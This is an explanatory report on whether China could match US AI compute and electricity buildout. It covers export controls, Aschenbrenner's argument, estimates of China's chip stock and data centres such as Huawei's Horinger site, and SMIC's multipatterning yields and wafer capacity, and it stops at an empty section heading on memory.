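# China's Capacity to Match United States AI Compute and Electricity Buildout

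## What is the argument that China could outbuild the United States?

Companies train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models in data centres that hold thousands of specialised processors and use as much electricity as a town or, for the largest, a city. The processing capacity available for this work is usually called compute. American firms have had more compute than Chinese firms throughout the current AI boom, and since October 2022 the US government has restricted the sale to China of the most advanced processors and the machines that make them.

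A common argument is that this lead is fragile because China builds faster. China adds far more electricity than the United States and can make usable AI chips despite the restrictions, so a determined Chinese government could match or overtake the largest American data centres. The best-known version appeared in June 2024 in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Opponents reply that more power stations are of little use without chips to power, and that the restrictions keep chips scarce.

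### Chips, memory and the firms that make them

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built to do the huge numbers of multiplications and additions that AI models require, many of them at the same time. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs the leading ones, including the H100 and the newer B300. It owns no chip factories, so Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes these chips for it. In China, the main designer is Huawei, whose AI chips are called Ascend, and the main manufacturer of advanced chips is Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC).

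Manufacturers label their technology by process node, a generation of chipmaking named in nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre). The number no longer measures any particular part of the chip, but a smaller number still means denser transistors, and so more calculation from the same silicon and electricity. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, is a 7 nm chip, and the H100 belongs to the 5 nm generation. For the finest patterns, factories use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints with light of very short wavelength. China cannot buy EUV machines, so SMIC uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, whose light is too coarse to print a 7 nm pattern in one pass. SMIC still reached 7 nm in 2022 by splitting a complex pattern into several simpler ones and printing them one after another. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS),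 compares this technique to overlaying stencils.

Each extra exposure takes machine time and can introduce errors that lower the yield, which is the share of manufactured chips that work. A factory with a 30 percent yield has to process twice as much silicon as one with a 60 percent yield to make the same number of working chips, so estimating a factory's output requires knowing its yield as well as its size.

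An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor that supply it with data quickly so that it does not sit idle. South Korean firms dominate the HBM market, and the leading Chinese contender is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT). A shortage of HBM can therefore limit the output of finished AI chips even when processors are plentiful.

### Export controls from 2022 to 2024

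According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, the United States first blocked China's access to the chips, then to the tools for designing and making them, and then to the components China might use to build such tools itself. The United States had already targeted Huawei with a 2020 rule that applies US export controls to any firm that uses American technology to make chips for Huawei, even if the firm's factory is in Taiwan.

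The first general rules date from 7 October 2022. Under the rules described in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), exporters needed a licence to send China advanced AI chips, which at the time meant Nvidia's A100 and H100. They also needed one to supply factories in China that make processors with modern transistor designs at 16 or 14 nm or below, or memory chips beyond set densities. By default, the Bureau would refuse licences to supply Chinese-owned factories. Washington then negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands, where other leading makers of chipmaking equipment are based, to align their rules with its own.

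Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for China with slower links between chips. On 17 October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced new rules in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023). The rules dropped link speed as a criterion, added a limit on performance density, and required licences for sales to any company headquartered in China, including its subsidiaries elsewhere. Nvidia then designed the H20 for the new limits, with much slower arithmetic but fast memory.

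On 2 December 2024 the United States imposed export controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The package, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024), also covered 24 types of chipmaking equipment and added 140 organisations to the Entity List, a register of buyers who need a licence for American technology. CXMT was still not on that list in September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), and could keep buying American tools. Since January 2025 the United States has tightened some controls and loosened others.

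### How to measure chips and power

Some AI chips do several times the work of others, so analysts convert chip counts to a common unit. One H100-equivalent (H100e) is the peak arithmetic speed of one Nvidia H100, so a thousand chips that are each half as fast make 500 H100e. The B300-equivalent (B300e) is based on Nvidia's newer B300 chip. One B300e is about 2.5 H100e at 8-bit precision, which means the chip uses eight binary digits for each number. Chips calculate faster with fewer digits, but some gain more than others, so the conversion rate between two chips depends on the precision.

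The H100e measures only peak arithmetic speed, so it leaves out differences in memory, networking and software. Nvidia's H200 counts as about one H100e because it has roughly the same peak speed as the H100, but its faster memory makes it the better chip for many jobs. Nvidia made the A800 by cutting the speed of the A100's chip-to-chip link from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second, which does not affect its H100e figure. Software determines how much of the peak speed engineers can use. Chris McGuire notes in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, that Huawei's Ascend 910C comes close to the H100 on paper, but that researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek found it performed only 60 percent as well.

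Generating capacity, measured in gigawatts (GW), is the most power that plants can produce at one moment. Generation, measured in terawatt-hours (TWh), is the energy they deliver over time. One gigawatt of capacity running at full output all year delivers 8.76 TWh, but few plants run that way. A plant's capacity factor is its average output as a share of its maximum. Over a year, 100 GW yields about 175 TWh at a capacity factor of 20 percent, which is plausible for solar panels, and about 790 TWh at 90 percent, which is typical of a well-run nuclear fleet. Two countries can therefore add the same capacity and generate very different amounts of energy. For data centres, IT power is the power the computers can draw, excluding cooling and other overhead.

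### Aschenbrenner's premises

Aschenbrenner started with the growth of the largest training clusters, groups of AI chips that work together on a single model. In *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, one chapter of the series, he extended a trend of roughly threefold annual growth, beginning with the cluster that trained OpenAI's GPT-4. He called the results back-of-the-envelope calculations.

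| Year | Largest cluster (H100e) | Cost | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 10,000 | about $500 million | about 10 megawatts |
| 2024 | about 100,000 | billions of dollars | about 100 megawatts |
| 2026 | about 1 million | tens of billions | about 1 GW |
| 2028 | about 10 million | hundreds of billions | about 10 GW |
| 2030 | about 100 million | over $1 trillion | about 100 GW |

The power column assumes one kilowatt per H100e, including cooling and other overhead. A 100 GW cluster running all year would use 876 TWh, about a fifth of the 4,250 TWh the United States was generating annually. His case for China rests on five premises.

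1. **Chips at 7 nm are good enough.** SMIC can make them, and the A100 showed that a 7 nm chip can train large models. Aschenbrenner held that most of the gains in AI chips had come from better design, and he thought China was probably stealing Nvidia's designs already.

2. **Huawei's chips are only two to three times worse for the money.** He priced the Ascend 910B at about $17,000 and judged it similar to an A100. An H100 cost $20,000 to $25,000 and did perhaps three times as much work, which gives Nvidia an advantage of 2 to 2.6 times per dollar. He considered that bearable, because manufacturing makes up a small part of the bill. By his figures, making an Nvidia chip, memory and packaging included, costs less than 20 percent of its selling price, and chips are 50 to 60 percent of the cost of a data centre. If manufacturing cost three times as much and nothing else changed, the whole data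 centre would cost less than a quarter more.

3. **Power will limit the largest clusters before chips do.** In 2024 AI chips took up probably less than a tenth of TSMC's most advanced production, and a full year of that production could supply the processors for the trillion-dollar cluster. Spare electricity on the scale of 10 GW hardly existed, and new power plants and transmission lines took longer to get than chips.

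4. **China is better at building power.** Over the previous decade, he wrote, China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States had in total, while American capacity stayed about flat. He blamed environmental review, permits and regulation for the American delays.

5. **Stolen algorithms would supply the rest.** Aschenbrenner attributed at least half of AI progress to better methods, and expected the American advantage there to be worth a cluster 10 or even 100 times bigger within a few years. He also thought security at American laboratories so weak that China could take the methods, or the finished models themselves. To the objection that stolen recipes are useless without practical experience, he answered that Chinese laboratories had already trained large models and that the key ideas would fit into an hour's call.

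The second and fourth premises support each other. Aschenbrenner acknowledged that Chinese chips might also do half as much work per watt, in which case the 2030 cluster would need about 200 GW. A country with spare electricity could accept that lower efficiency.

He was less sure about chips than summaries of his argument tend to suggest. He wrote that SMIC's yield was debated and called the quantity of 7 nm chips it could produce "a critical open question", though he saw "at least a very reasonable chance" of large-scale production within a few years. He added in a footnote that Huawei still depended on Western HBM, which he was surprised to find was not export-controlled, and that CXMT was not expected to have samples until the following year. The December 2024 rules restricting HBM exports came six months after he wrote. He also thought the United States could power even the 100 GW cluster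 with natural gas if it chose to allow it, and calculated that this would take about 1,200 new wells and $100 billion of power plants. The Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, was also worried about the country's current course and warned that power shortages were already driving American AI firms abroad.

The argument also depends on Beijing wanting to race. Aschenbrenner expected the Chinese leadership to mobilise once the value of advanced AI became plain. The commentator Richard Hanania doubted this in a reply to Aschenbrenner's essays. He noted that China had imprisoned the scientist who created the first gene-edited babies, though a state seeking only power might have backed him. Brookings describes Chinese policymakers as more interested in efficient models and wide adoption of AI than in a single contest over compute.

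Aschenbrenner thought the length of the lead mattered as much as its existence. He expected AI systems to start automating AI research and then to surpass human ability within months, giving whoever got there first a decisive military advantage. He thought a country two years ahead could stop for, say, six months to make its systems safe, and could later offer its rivals a deal on limiting the technology, but a country only two months ahead would not pause.

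### The case that chips are the limit

McGuire accepts that China equals or surpasses the United States in power generation, talent, data and algorithms, but rejects the conclusion that it could outbuild the United States. He argues that the American edge rests on compute alone. A country's output of compute is the number of chips it makes multiplied by the performance of each, and export controls hold down both. Without EUV machines, SMIC stays near 7 nm, which limits performance, while controls on other tools and on HBM limit the number of chips. Demand is also rising, with the compute used in a leading training run growing about 4.2 times a year since 2018. If he is right, China would have few extra chips to run on the electricity from new power stations. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, likewise calls the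 chip shortage the most significant threat to China's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030.

Some critics of the chip bans accept that the bottleneck exists. ITIF (2025), a technology-policy think tank in Washington, argues that broad bans on chip sales hasten China's progress, but it supports the controls on chipmaking machines, which it considers a significant near-term chokepoint. CSIS suggests that total compute may not be the right measure, because China could trail far behind on it and still gather enough chips in one place for a single laboratory to match the leading American ones. CSIS expects this to become much harder once one model requires millions of chips.

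### What can be tested

Several parts of the dispute turn on quantities that analysts can estimate, and the evidence for one says little about the others.

- The size of the present gap. Recent figures differ even here: Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage at about nine to one, while Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts it at roughly seven.
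- How many working AI chips SMIC can make, and whether CXMT can supply enough HBM to go with them.
- How far Huawei's chips fall short of Nvidia's in real use, once memory, networking and software count.
- How much foreign compute China can still buy, smuggle or rent. Imports and rentals could weaken the case that chips are the limit without any success at SMIC.
- Whether China is adding usable electricity faster, in terawatt-hours as well as gigawatts, and whether a shortage of power is in fact holding back American data centres.
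- Whether cheap and plentiful power can make up for inefficient chips, and at what point the number of chips becomes the limit again.
- Whether Chinese chipmaking could catch up after 2030, when the largest clusters may need far more chips than SMIC can make today.
- How many months of lead in AI a given advantage in compute buys, especially if methods leak or rivals copy them.

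## How much AI computing power does each country have?

Neither the American nor the Chinese government publishes a full count of the AI chips its developers can use, so every figure for the American lead is an estimate. The two main methods are to add up the chips that companies have sold, smuggled or rented out, and to estimate from overhead images how many chips data centres could hold. Recent estimates of the ratio of American to Chinese computing power range from about 5 to 1 to about 11 to 1, and much of that spread comes from differences in what analysts count and when.

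### A count of China's chips

In spring 2026, the China-focused newsletter ChinaTalk published *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a detailed tally of China's AI computing power. The tally converts every chip to H100 equivalents (H100e) at 8-bit precision and adds up four sources.

| Source of compute | Central estimate (H100e) | Range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Chips imported legally | 463,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
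| Chips smuggled into China | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chips designed in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips abroad, used by remote access | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The total is about 14 percent of the 20 million H100e that the world's leading chip designers had supplied by then, according to the research group Epoch AI.

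The first row is the most reliable, because the sellers are public companies whose filings show their sales to China. The domestic figure is based on company reports, and Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of it. ChinaTalk had to estimate smuggling and remote access by simulation, giving each unknown quantity a range of plausible values, drawing from those ranges at random many thousands of times, and taking the median result. Such estimates can change a lot with new information. News of an alleged plot by executives of the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China raised the median for smuggling in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

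In a companion article, Nick Corvino instead estimated demand, meaning how much compute Chinese companies would need to train and serve the models they offer. He also arrived at roughly 2.8 million H100e. The writers finished both estimates before comparing notes, so the agreement is somewhat reassuring, though ChinaTalk is confident only that the number is right to within a factor of ten.

The overall range was calculated by adding the four low ends and the four high ends, so it is wider than a true 90 percent range unless all four errors run in the same direction. The domestic count is also out of date. ChinaTalk used a figure of 650,000 Huawei Ascend 910C chips, while Epoch AI's later data put sales at 907,000 by the end of March 2026. Using the later figure adds about 200,000 H100e, which is well within the uncertainty.

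### Why different counts give different ratios

A secondhand account of *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China*, a December 2026 report by Konstantin Pilz and Saif Khan for the Institute for Progress, gives four ratios for the United States and China.

| What the estimate counts | United States to China |
|---|---|
| Compute of the top five developers in each country | 10 to 1 (80 percent interval 6 to 18) |
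| Compute by the location of the chips | about 11 to 1 |
| Compute by the nationality of the user | 8.1 to 1 |
| Memory bandwidth of the top five developers | 6.2 to 1 |

The gap between the second and third rows comes from chips that Chinese companies use in other countries. A chip in Malaysia that ByteDance rents does nothing for China in a count by location, but it belongs to China in a count by user. ChinaTalk's figures show how much this can matter. They put about 1.8 million H100e inside China, against ten times as much in the rest of the world. Once the million or so H100e of remote access moves to the Chinese side, the ratio drops to about 6 to 1. (Those ratios set China against all other countries together, so they are not direct estimates of the American lead.)

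The first row measures concentration. A developer can only train on the chips it controls, while a national total includes those belonging to cloud providers, universities and companies with no plan to train a leading model. The same account gives an average of 1.37 million B300-equivalents for the five American developers and 130,000 for the five Chinese ones, or about 3.4 million and 325,000 H100e at 2.5 H100e per B300. The interval of 6 to 18 covers nearly every other recent estimate, including Parrack's 9 to 1 and Dan Wang's 7 to 1.

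The fourth row measures a different quantity, memory bandwidth, which is the speed at which a chip can move data between its memory and its processor. When a language model generates an answer, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again for each new piece of text, so bandwidth often limits how fast the chip can serve users. Training depends more on arithmetic speed because it does many more calculations for each byte read.

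China does better on bandwidth largely because of the H20, the chip Nvidia designed to fit the 2023 rules. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million of them, which ChinaTalk counts as only 224,000 H100e. But by Nvidia's specifications, an H20 moves 4 terabytes a second, compared with 3.35 for an H100, so by bandwidth those purchases equal nearly 1.8 million H100s. The arithmetic ratio is more useful for judging who can train the largest model, and the bandwidth ratio for judging who can run models for many users.

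Older estimates also differ because the stock of chips grows quickly. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites Epoch AI figures that gave the United States about 70 percent of the world's AI compute and China about 15 percent, or roughly 5 to 1. It also cites a RAND estimate that the American advantage in high-performance clusters could be as much as tenfold. The gap in annual production is wider than the gap in stock. Huawei makes roughly one twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026).

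### Huawei's Horinger site, step by step

Chip counts are a poor guide to how many chips China can gather in one place. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), an Epoch AI study, examines one of the country's largest AI data centres. Land clearing for the campus, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, began in October 2023.

Cottier and Bye started with commercial satellite images, which show three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. The roofs in the North zone have few or no visible cooling units, while those in the West and South zones have dense rows of them. AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power in a given space as the industry average, so they need more cooling. Cottier and Bye therefore excluded the North zone and kept four buildings.

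The second step was to estimate how much power the computers could draw, based on the cooling equipment. Almost all the electricity a computer draws becomes heat that the building has to remove, so the cooling capacity limits the computers' power. Cottier and Bye used the type, size and number of cooling units on each roof to estimate how much heat the equipment could remove, and arrived at 286 megawatts (MW) of IT power for the four buildings together.

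They then looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image shows what appears to be water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, the fans have coloured "ghosts" because a satellite camera records different colours at slightly different moments, and turning blades move in between. Three buildings showed signs of running by August 2026. The fourth, in the West zone, showed none, and they expect it to open in December.

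A finished building may still have empty racks, so Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) multiplies capacity by the reported share of racks in use in the surrounding district, about 76 percent. This lowers the estimate for the four buildings from 286 MW to 216 MW, of which the three in operation account for 170 MW.

Satellite images don't show the chips, so Cottier and Bye estimated them from sales records. They assumed that each building holds the chips Huawei was selling about four months before installation. This gave an estimate of 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. With the 910C worth about 0.76 of an H100, the site comes to 81,000 H100e, with a 90 percent interval of 36,000 to 141,000. As a check against Huawei's total sales, they calculated that Horinger would have taken about 11 percent of all 910Cs, which they consider plausible.

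SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, is the world's largest AI data centre by compute. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates its capacity at 1,112,000 H100e. Horinger has about 7 percent as much, or between 3 and 13 percent given the uncertainty in its own estimate. The Colossus estimate is more certain because SpaceX disclosed its processor counts to investors, and the cooling equipment and gas turbines visible on site are consistent with those counts.

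Horinger reached about 80,000 H100e in August 2026. Epoch AI's records show that the largest data centre in the world, a Google site, had almost exactly the same capacity two years earlier. Only one more AI building was under construction at Horinger that month. Epoch AI expects it to open in early 2028 with Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips, bringing the site to 141,000 H100e. Colossus 2 should reach 1,824,000 H100e a year before that. One report mentions a second phase that could bring the Horinger campus to 50 buildings, but Epoch AI treats it as unconfirmed.

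### Other large Chinese sites

Cottier and Bye searched the main Chinese data-centre hubs and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, one that Huawei operates in Wuhu and one that the data-centre company VNET operates in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. The table compares the sites for which Epoch AI gives detailed figures.

| Site | Chips | IT power | Compute (H100e) | Date of estimate |
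|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, United States | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | August 2026 |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab, China | Huawei Ascend 910C | 221 MW | 123,000 | October 2026 |
| Huawei Horinger, China | Huawei Ascend 910C and 910B | 170 MW | 81,000 | November 2026 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei, China | Nvidia H20 | 169 MW | 32,000 | July 2026 |

The United States has other AI data centers comparable in scale to Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists a site that Amazon built for Anthropic at 1,037 MW and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, at 824 MW.

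VNET's data centre in Ulanqab is the best candidate for a Chinese site that could narrow the gap with the largest US sites. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) projects that it will reach 388,000 H100e in late 2027, a little over a fifth of what Colossus 2 should have by then. But the computing power of the world's largest data centre has doubled every seven months since 2024. If that continued, the largest would have nearly 5 million H100e in September 2027, and VNET's would have about 8 percent as much. Epoch AI speculates that ByteDance may own and use the chips at VNET's site. Many other operators have data centres in the city, and Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud runs nearly half of the city's data centres.

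Zhangbei, like the H20 chip, compares better on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic speed. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026) puts the site's compute at less than half of Horinger's, on the same power. Its 32,000 H100e is equivalent to about 210,000 H20s, at about 0.15 H100e each. Colossus 2 has 35 times Zhangbei's arithmetic speed but only about four times its memory bandwidth.

In July 2026, Bloomberg reported on a Chinese site that sounds much larger than any of these. According to Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips*, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the AI developer Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, had finished a one-gigawatt data centre and switched on part of it. Z.ai intends to train its GLM models there. The source did not name the chip supplier, but Z.ai's recent history suggests it is Huawei.

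A gigawatt would give the site as much power as Colossus 2, but the site is unlikely to be full. At Horinger's ratio of compute to power, a gigawatt of IT power would support about 480,000 H100e. That would take about 630,000 Ascend 910Cs, more than two-thirds of all that Huawei had sold by the end of March. The same source said that Z.ai had built or was operating several clusters of more than 10,000 chips each, but 10,000 Ascend 910Cs equal only about 7,600 H100e. The gigawatt figure probably either refers to the power the site could eventually draw or includes cooling and other overhead, and the compute in use today likely accounts for only a small part of it.

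### Official totals in exaflops

Chinese officials publish national totals of computing power, usually in exaflops (billions of billions of calculations a second). Tao reports that China had 788 exaflops in June 2025, and that the market research firm IDC expected 1,037 by the end of that year. A reader responding to ChinaTalk's count pointed to a government speech that gave 1,590 for the same date.

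The number of H100s these figures represent depends on the numerical precision used. An H100 peaks at about 2 petaflops (thousandths of an exaflop) with 8-bit numbers, 1 petaflop with 16-bit numbers and 0.07 petaflops with ordinary 32-bit numbers. Tao's figure is at 16 bits. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) gives a government target of 300 exaflops for 2025, measured at 32 bits. Taken at face value, 300 exaflops would equal 150,000 H100s at 8 bits, 300,000 at 16 bits or about 4.5 million at 32 bits. The programme behind the target also includes supercomputing centres and hundreds of ordinary large data centres, so the total may not refer to AI chips alone.

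News reports often give a data centre's petaflops without stating the numerical precision. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* repeats a claim that a 24,000-petaflop centre in Xinjiang equals about 12,000 H100s. That is correct if the petaflops are measured at 8 bits, but at 16 bits the centre would equal 24,000 H100s. China Daily calls a 6,700-petaflop centre near Horinger the largest that any telecom operator runs as a single unit. That is 3,400 to 6,800 H100e, depending on the precision, and either way less than a tenth of Huawei's site in the same district.

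If the official total of 1,590 exaflops is measured at 16-bit precision, it equals about 1.6 million H100e, close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million for chips inside China. If it is measured at 8-bit precision, it equals about 800,000. The official total is therefore compatible with the outside estimates, but it can't confirm them unless we know the precision and which machines officials included.

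### Capital spending

Investment gives an early indication of how many chips each country will have. Brookings reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese investors, planned to spend more than $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI in 2025.

*The U.S. Can Win the AI Race*, an opinion article in DC Journal, quotes a Goldman Sachs forecast that capital spending across China's cloud industry would rise 65 percent to $70 billion in 2025. The American figure covers a different year, but even if Chinese companies doubled their spending in 2026, the four American companies would still spend more than four times as much. The Chinese state may add to the Chinese total. 凤凰网科技's *消息称智谱建成大型AI数据中心* (2026), a Chinese account of the Bloomberg story on Z.ai, mentions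 a plan to put about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) into data centres over five years. That averages $59 billion a year, some of which the cloud companies may have already announced.

Spending is a rough guide to compute. The four American companies build around the world and also buy land, buildings and ordinary servers, and the group excludes SpaceX and OpenAI. Epoch AI's cost estimates for individual sites don't show how much compute Chinese companies get per dollar either. The estimates are about $38 million per megawatt for Horinger, Ulanqab, Zhangbei and Colossus 2 alike, which suggests that they were calculated from the power estimates rather than from what each owner paid.

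### What outside estimates can miss

Restricted Nvidia chips are the biggest risk of undercounting China's computing power. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article from the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that the firm's data show more than 1.5 gigawatts of these chips ended up in China. At Colossus 2's ratio of compute to power, that would be about 1.8 million H100e, four times ChinaTalk's central estimate for smuggling. The true equivalent is probably lower, because older Nvidia chips need more power for the same work. Replacing ChinaTalk's smuggling estimate with the full 1.8 million would raise China's total to about 4.1 million H100e and shrink an American lead of 10 to 1 to about 7 to 1.

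Satellite images also can't show which chips a data center uses, because a cooling tower looks the same whichever chips it serves. If the three working buildings at Horinger held Nvidia's latest chips, their 170 MW would support about 200,000 H100e, or 18 percent of Colossus 2. Huawei has strong reasons to use its own chips at its flagship site, so assuming Huawei chips is safer at Horinger than at Ulanqab, where even the owner of the chips is uncertain. Epoch AI's directory covers 99 sites worldwide, and compute spread over many small or older buildings is harder to find in satellite images.

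Other errors would overstate China's computing power. ChinaTalk did not subtract burned-out chips, and it assumed that Chinese chips run at their advertised speed. Nvidia would not service broken smuggled chips, which may make smuggled chips hard to use in large clusters. Remote access is the largest item in the count, and the companies that rent out the chips have the best evidence on it. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their compute serves firms headquartered in China, and none gave a figure.

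## How many AI chips can China make?

Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 5.9 million, according to Epoch AI's median estimates. Nvidia's chips are also several times faster, so Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia. Huawei accounts for roughly 80 percent of the AI compute that Chinese companies produce, so its output is a fair guide to China's.

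An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. In 2026, memory limits Huawei's production more than logic dies do. If memory became plentiful, production growth would depend on SMIC's logic-die capacity and yield, and estimates of both vary widely.

### Printing 7 nm patterns with DUV light

A lithography machine shines light through a patterned plate (a mask) onto a silicon disc (a wafer) with a light-sensitive coating. SMIC's best DUV machines use 193 nm light. In one exposure, they cannot print parallel lines much closer together than about 80 nm, but the finest wires on a 7 nm chip are about 40 nm apart.

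One solution is to print every second line, etch those lines into the wafer, coat it again and print the lines in between. Another is to print a set of lines, deposit a thin film on both sides of each and then remove the originals, which leaves two lines for every one printed. Repeating the process leaves four. Engineers then need further exposures to cut the lines to length.

A machine that can expose 200 wafers an hour finishes only 50 an hour if a layer needs four exposures, and the extra rounds of etching and coating need more machines too. The patterns also have to line up to within a few nanometres, because a misaligned exposure can ruin chips across the whole wafer. Every added step is another chance for a stray particle to land on the wafer.

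SMIC's densest process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. Epoch AI compares this with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Some analysts call N+3 a 7 nm process, while others call it 5 nm-class. TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to measure them, found it "significantly less scaled" than TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes, as quoted in Improve the News' *Will SMIC begin mass production of 5nm or 5nm class logic chips*. SMIC's next process, N+4, should be only about 20 percent denser.

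### How die size affects yield

If defects fall on a wafer at random, the share of dies with no defect is

Y = exp(−A × D)

where A is the area of the die and D is the average number of defects per unit of area. Yield therefore falls exponentially as dies get larger. Epoch AI illustrates this with Huawei's Kirin 9020 phone chip, which measures 137 mm², and assumes that 70 percent of them work. That implies about 0.0026 defects per square millimetre, or one for every 384 mm². At the same defect density, larger dies do much worse.

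| Die | Area | Average defects per die | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 phone chip | 137 mm² | 0.36 | 70% |
| Ascend 950 logic die | about 400 mm² | 1.04 | 35% |
| Ascend 910C logic die | about 665 mm² | 1.73 | 18% |
| Die near the maximum printable size | 800 mm² | 2.08 | 12% |

The Ascend 950 and the 910C each contain two logic dies, and the 950's dies are smaller. A standard 300 mm wafer has room for about 143 dies for the 950, of which about 50 would work at these yields, or 80 for the 910C, of which about 14 would work. One wafer would therefore supply 25 Ascend 950s or seven 910Cs. A 950 provides only about 50% as much compute as an H100, compared with 76% for the 910C, but a wafer of 950s would still provide more than twice as much compute as a wafer of 910Cs.

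This may explain why Huawei followed the 910C with a slower chip. McGuire took the drop in performance as a possible sign that Huawei was struggling to produce advanced chips in China, which is compatible with Epoch AI's view that Huawei probably made the dies smaller to improve yield. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* also describes joining small dies with advanced packaging as China's route to reasonable yields and large volumes.

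The formula understates how many dies a company can sell, because the company can switch off a damaged core and still sell the chip. Nvidia does this with the H100, which has 132 of its 144 processing blocks switched on. At the defect density above, about 37 percent of 400 mm² dies would have exactly one defect. If Huawei could sell all of those, the usable share would rise from 35 to 72 percent. In practice it could sell only some, because a defect in circuitry shared by the whole die usually makes the die unusable.

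SMIC does not publish its yields. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites reports that put SMIC's yield below 50 percent at 7 nm and TSMC's at 90 percent, and notes that the figure depends on the chip. If SMIC reached 50 percent on the 910C's large dies, the formula would give 66 percent for the Ascend 950's dies and 87 percent for the phone chip. Yields of 35 and 66 percent are therefore reasonable low and high cases for the Ascend 950.

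### How many wafers can Chinese factories process?

Estimates of SMIC's advanced capacity differ by a factor of two or more. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis article by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), gives what it calls a conservative estimate for 7 nm and below of 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. In February 2026 Nikkei reported that all of China was making fewer than 20,000 such wafers a month and aimed to reach 100,000 within one to two years. The research firm TrendForce, summarizing the Nikkei report, mentions a target of another 500,000 by 2030 but adds that export controls on equipment make growth on that scale uncertain.

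Analysts disagree partly because they define "advanced" differently. According to Shilov in *China to increase leading edge chip output by 5x in two years*, the bank UBS estimated 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month in 2025, but its category seems to include 22 and 28 nm chips. UBS's wording also doesn't make clear whether the figure is total capacity or capacity added in a year. Capacity can also exceed output, since a factory may have installed machines that are not yet producing.

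SMIC's financial results do not show how many AI chips China can make. SMIC used 93.7 percent of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026 (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*), but that figure covers the whole company, which also makes large numbers of older chips. Revenue reached another record, $3.19 billion, in the third quarter. SMIC's co-chief executive attributed the better-than-expected result to AI-related demand for power-management, specialty memory and controller chips (Ma, 2026, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). Those chips go into AI servers but are not AI accelerators.

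Other Chinese factories are only starting to make 7 nm chips. Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, planned a line for a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to Dawn's *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive*. Huawei is also building its own factories. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. They also cited reports that its factories could outproduce SMIC in 2026. In August 2026, James still described SMIC as China's only 7 nm-class contract manufacturer.

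TSMC is far ahead of China's chipmakers in both transistor density and volume. Its capacity for 2 nm chips alone will reach 100,000 wafers a month, according to TechNode's *TSMC's 2nm monthly capacity to reach 100,000 wafers* (2026). That equals China's reported target for 7 nm and 5 nm chips combined.

### Why memory is scarcer in 2026

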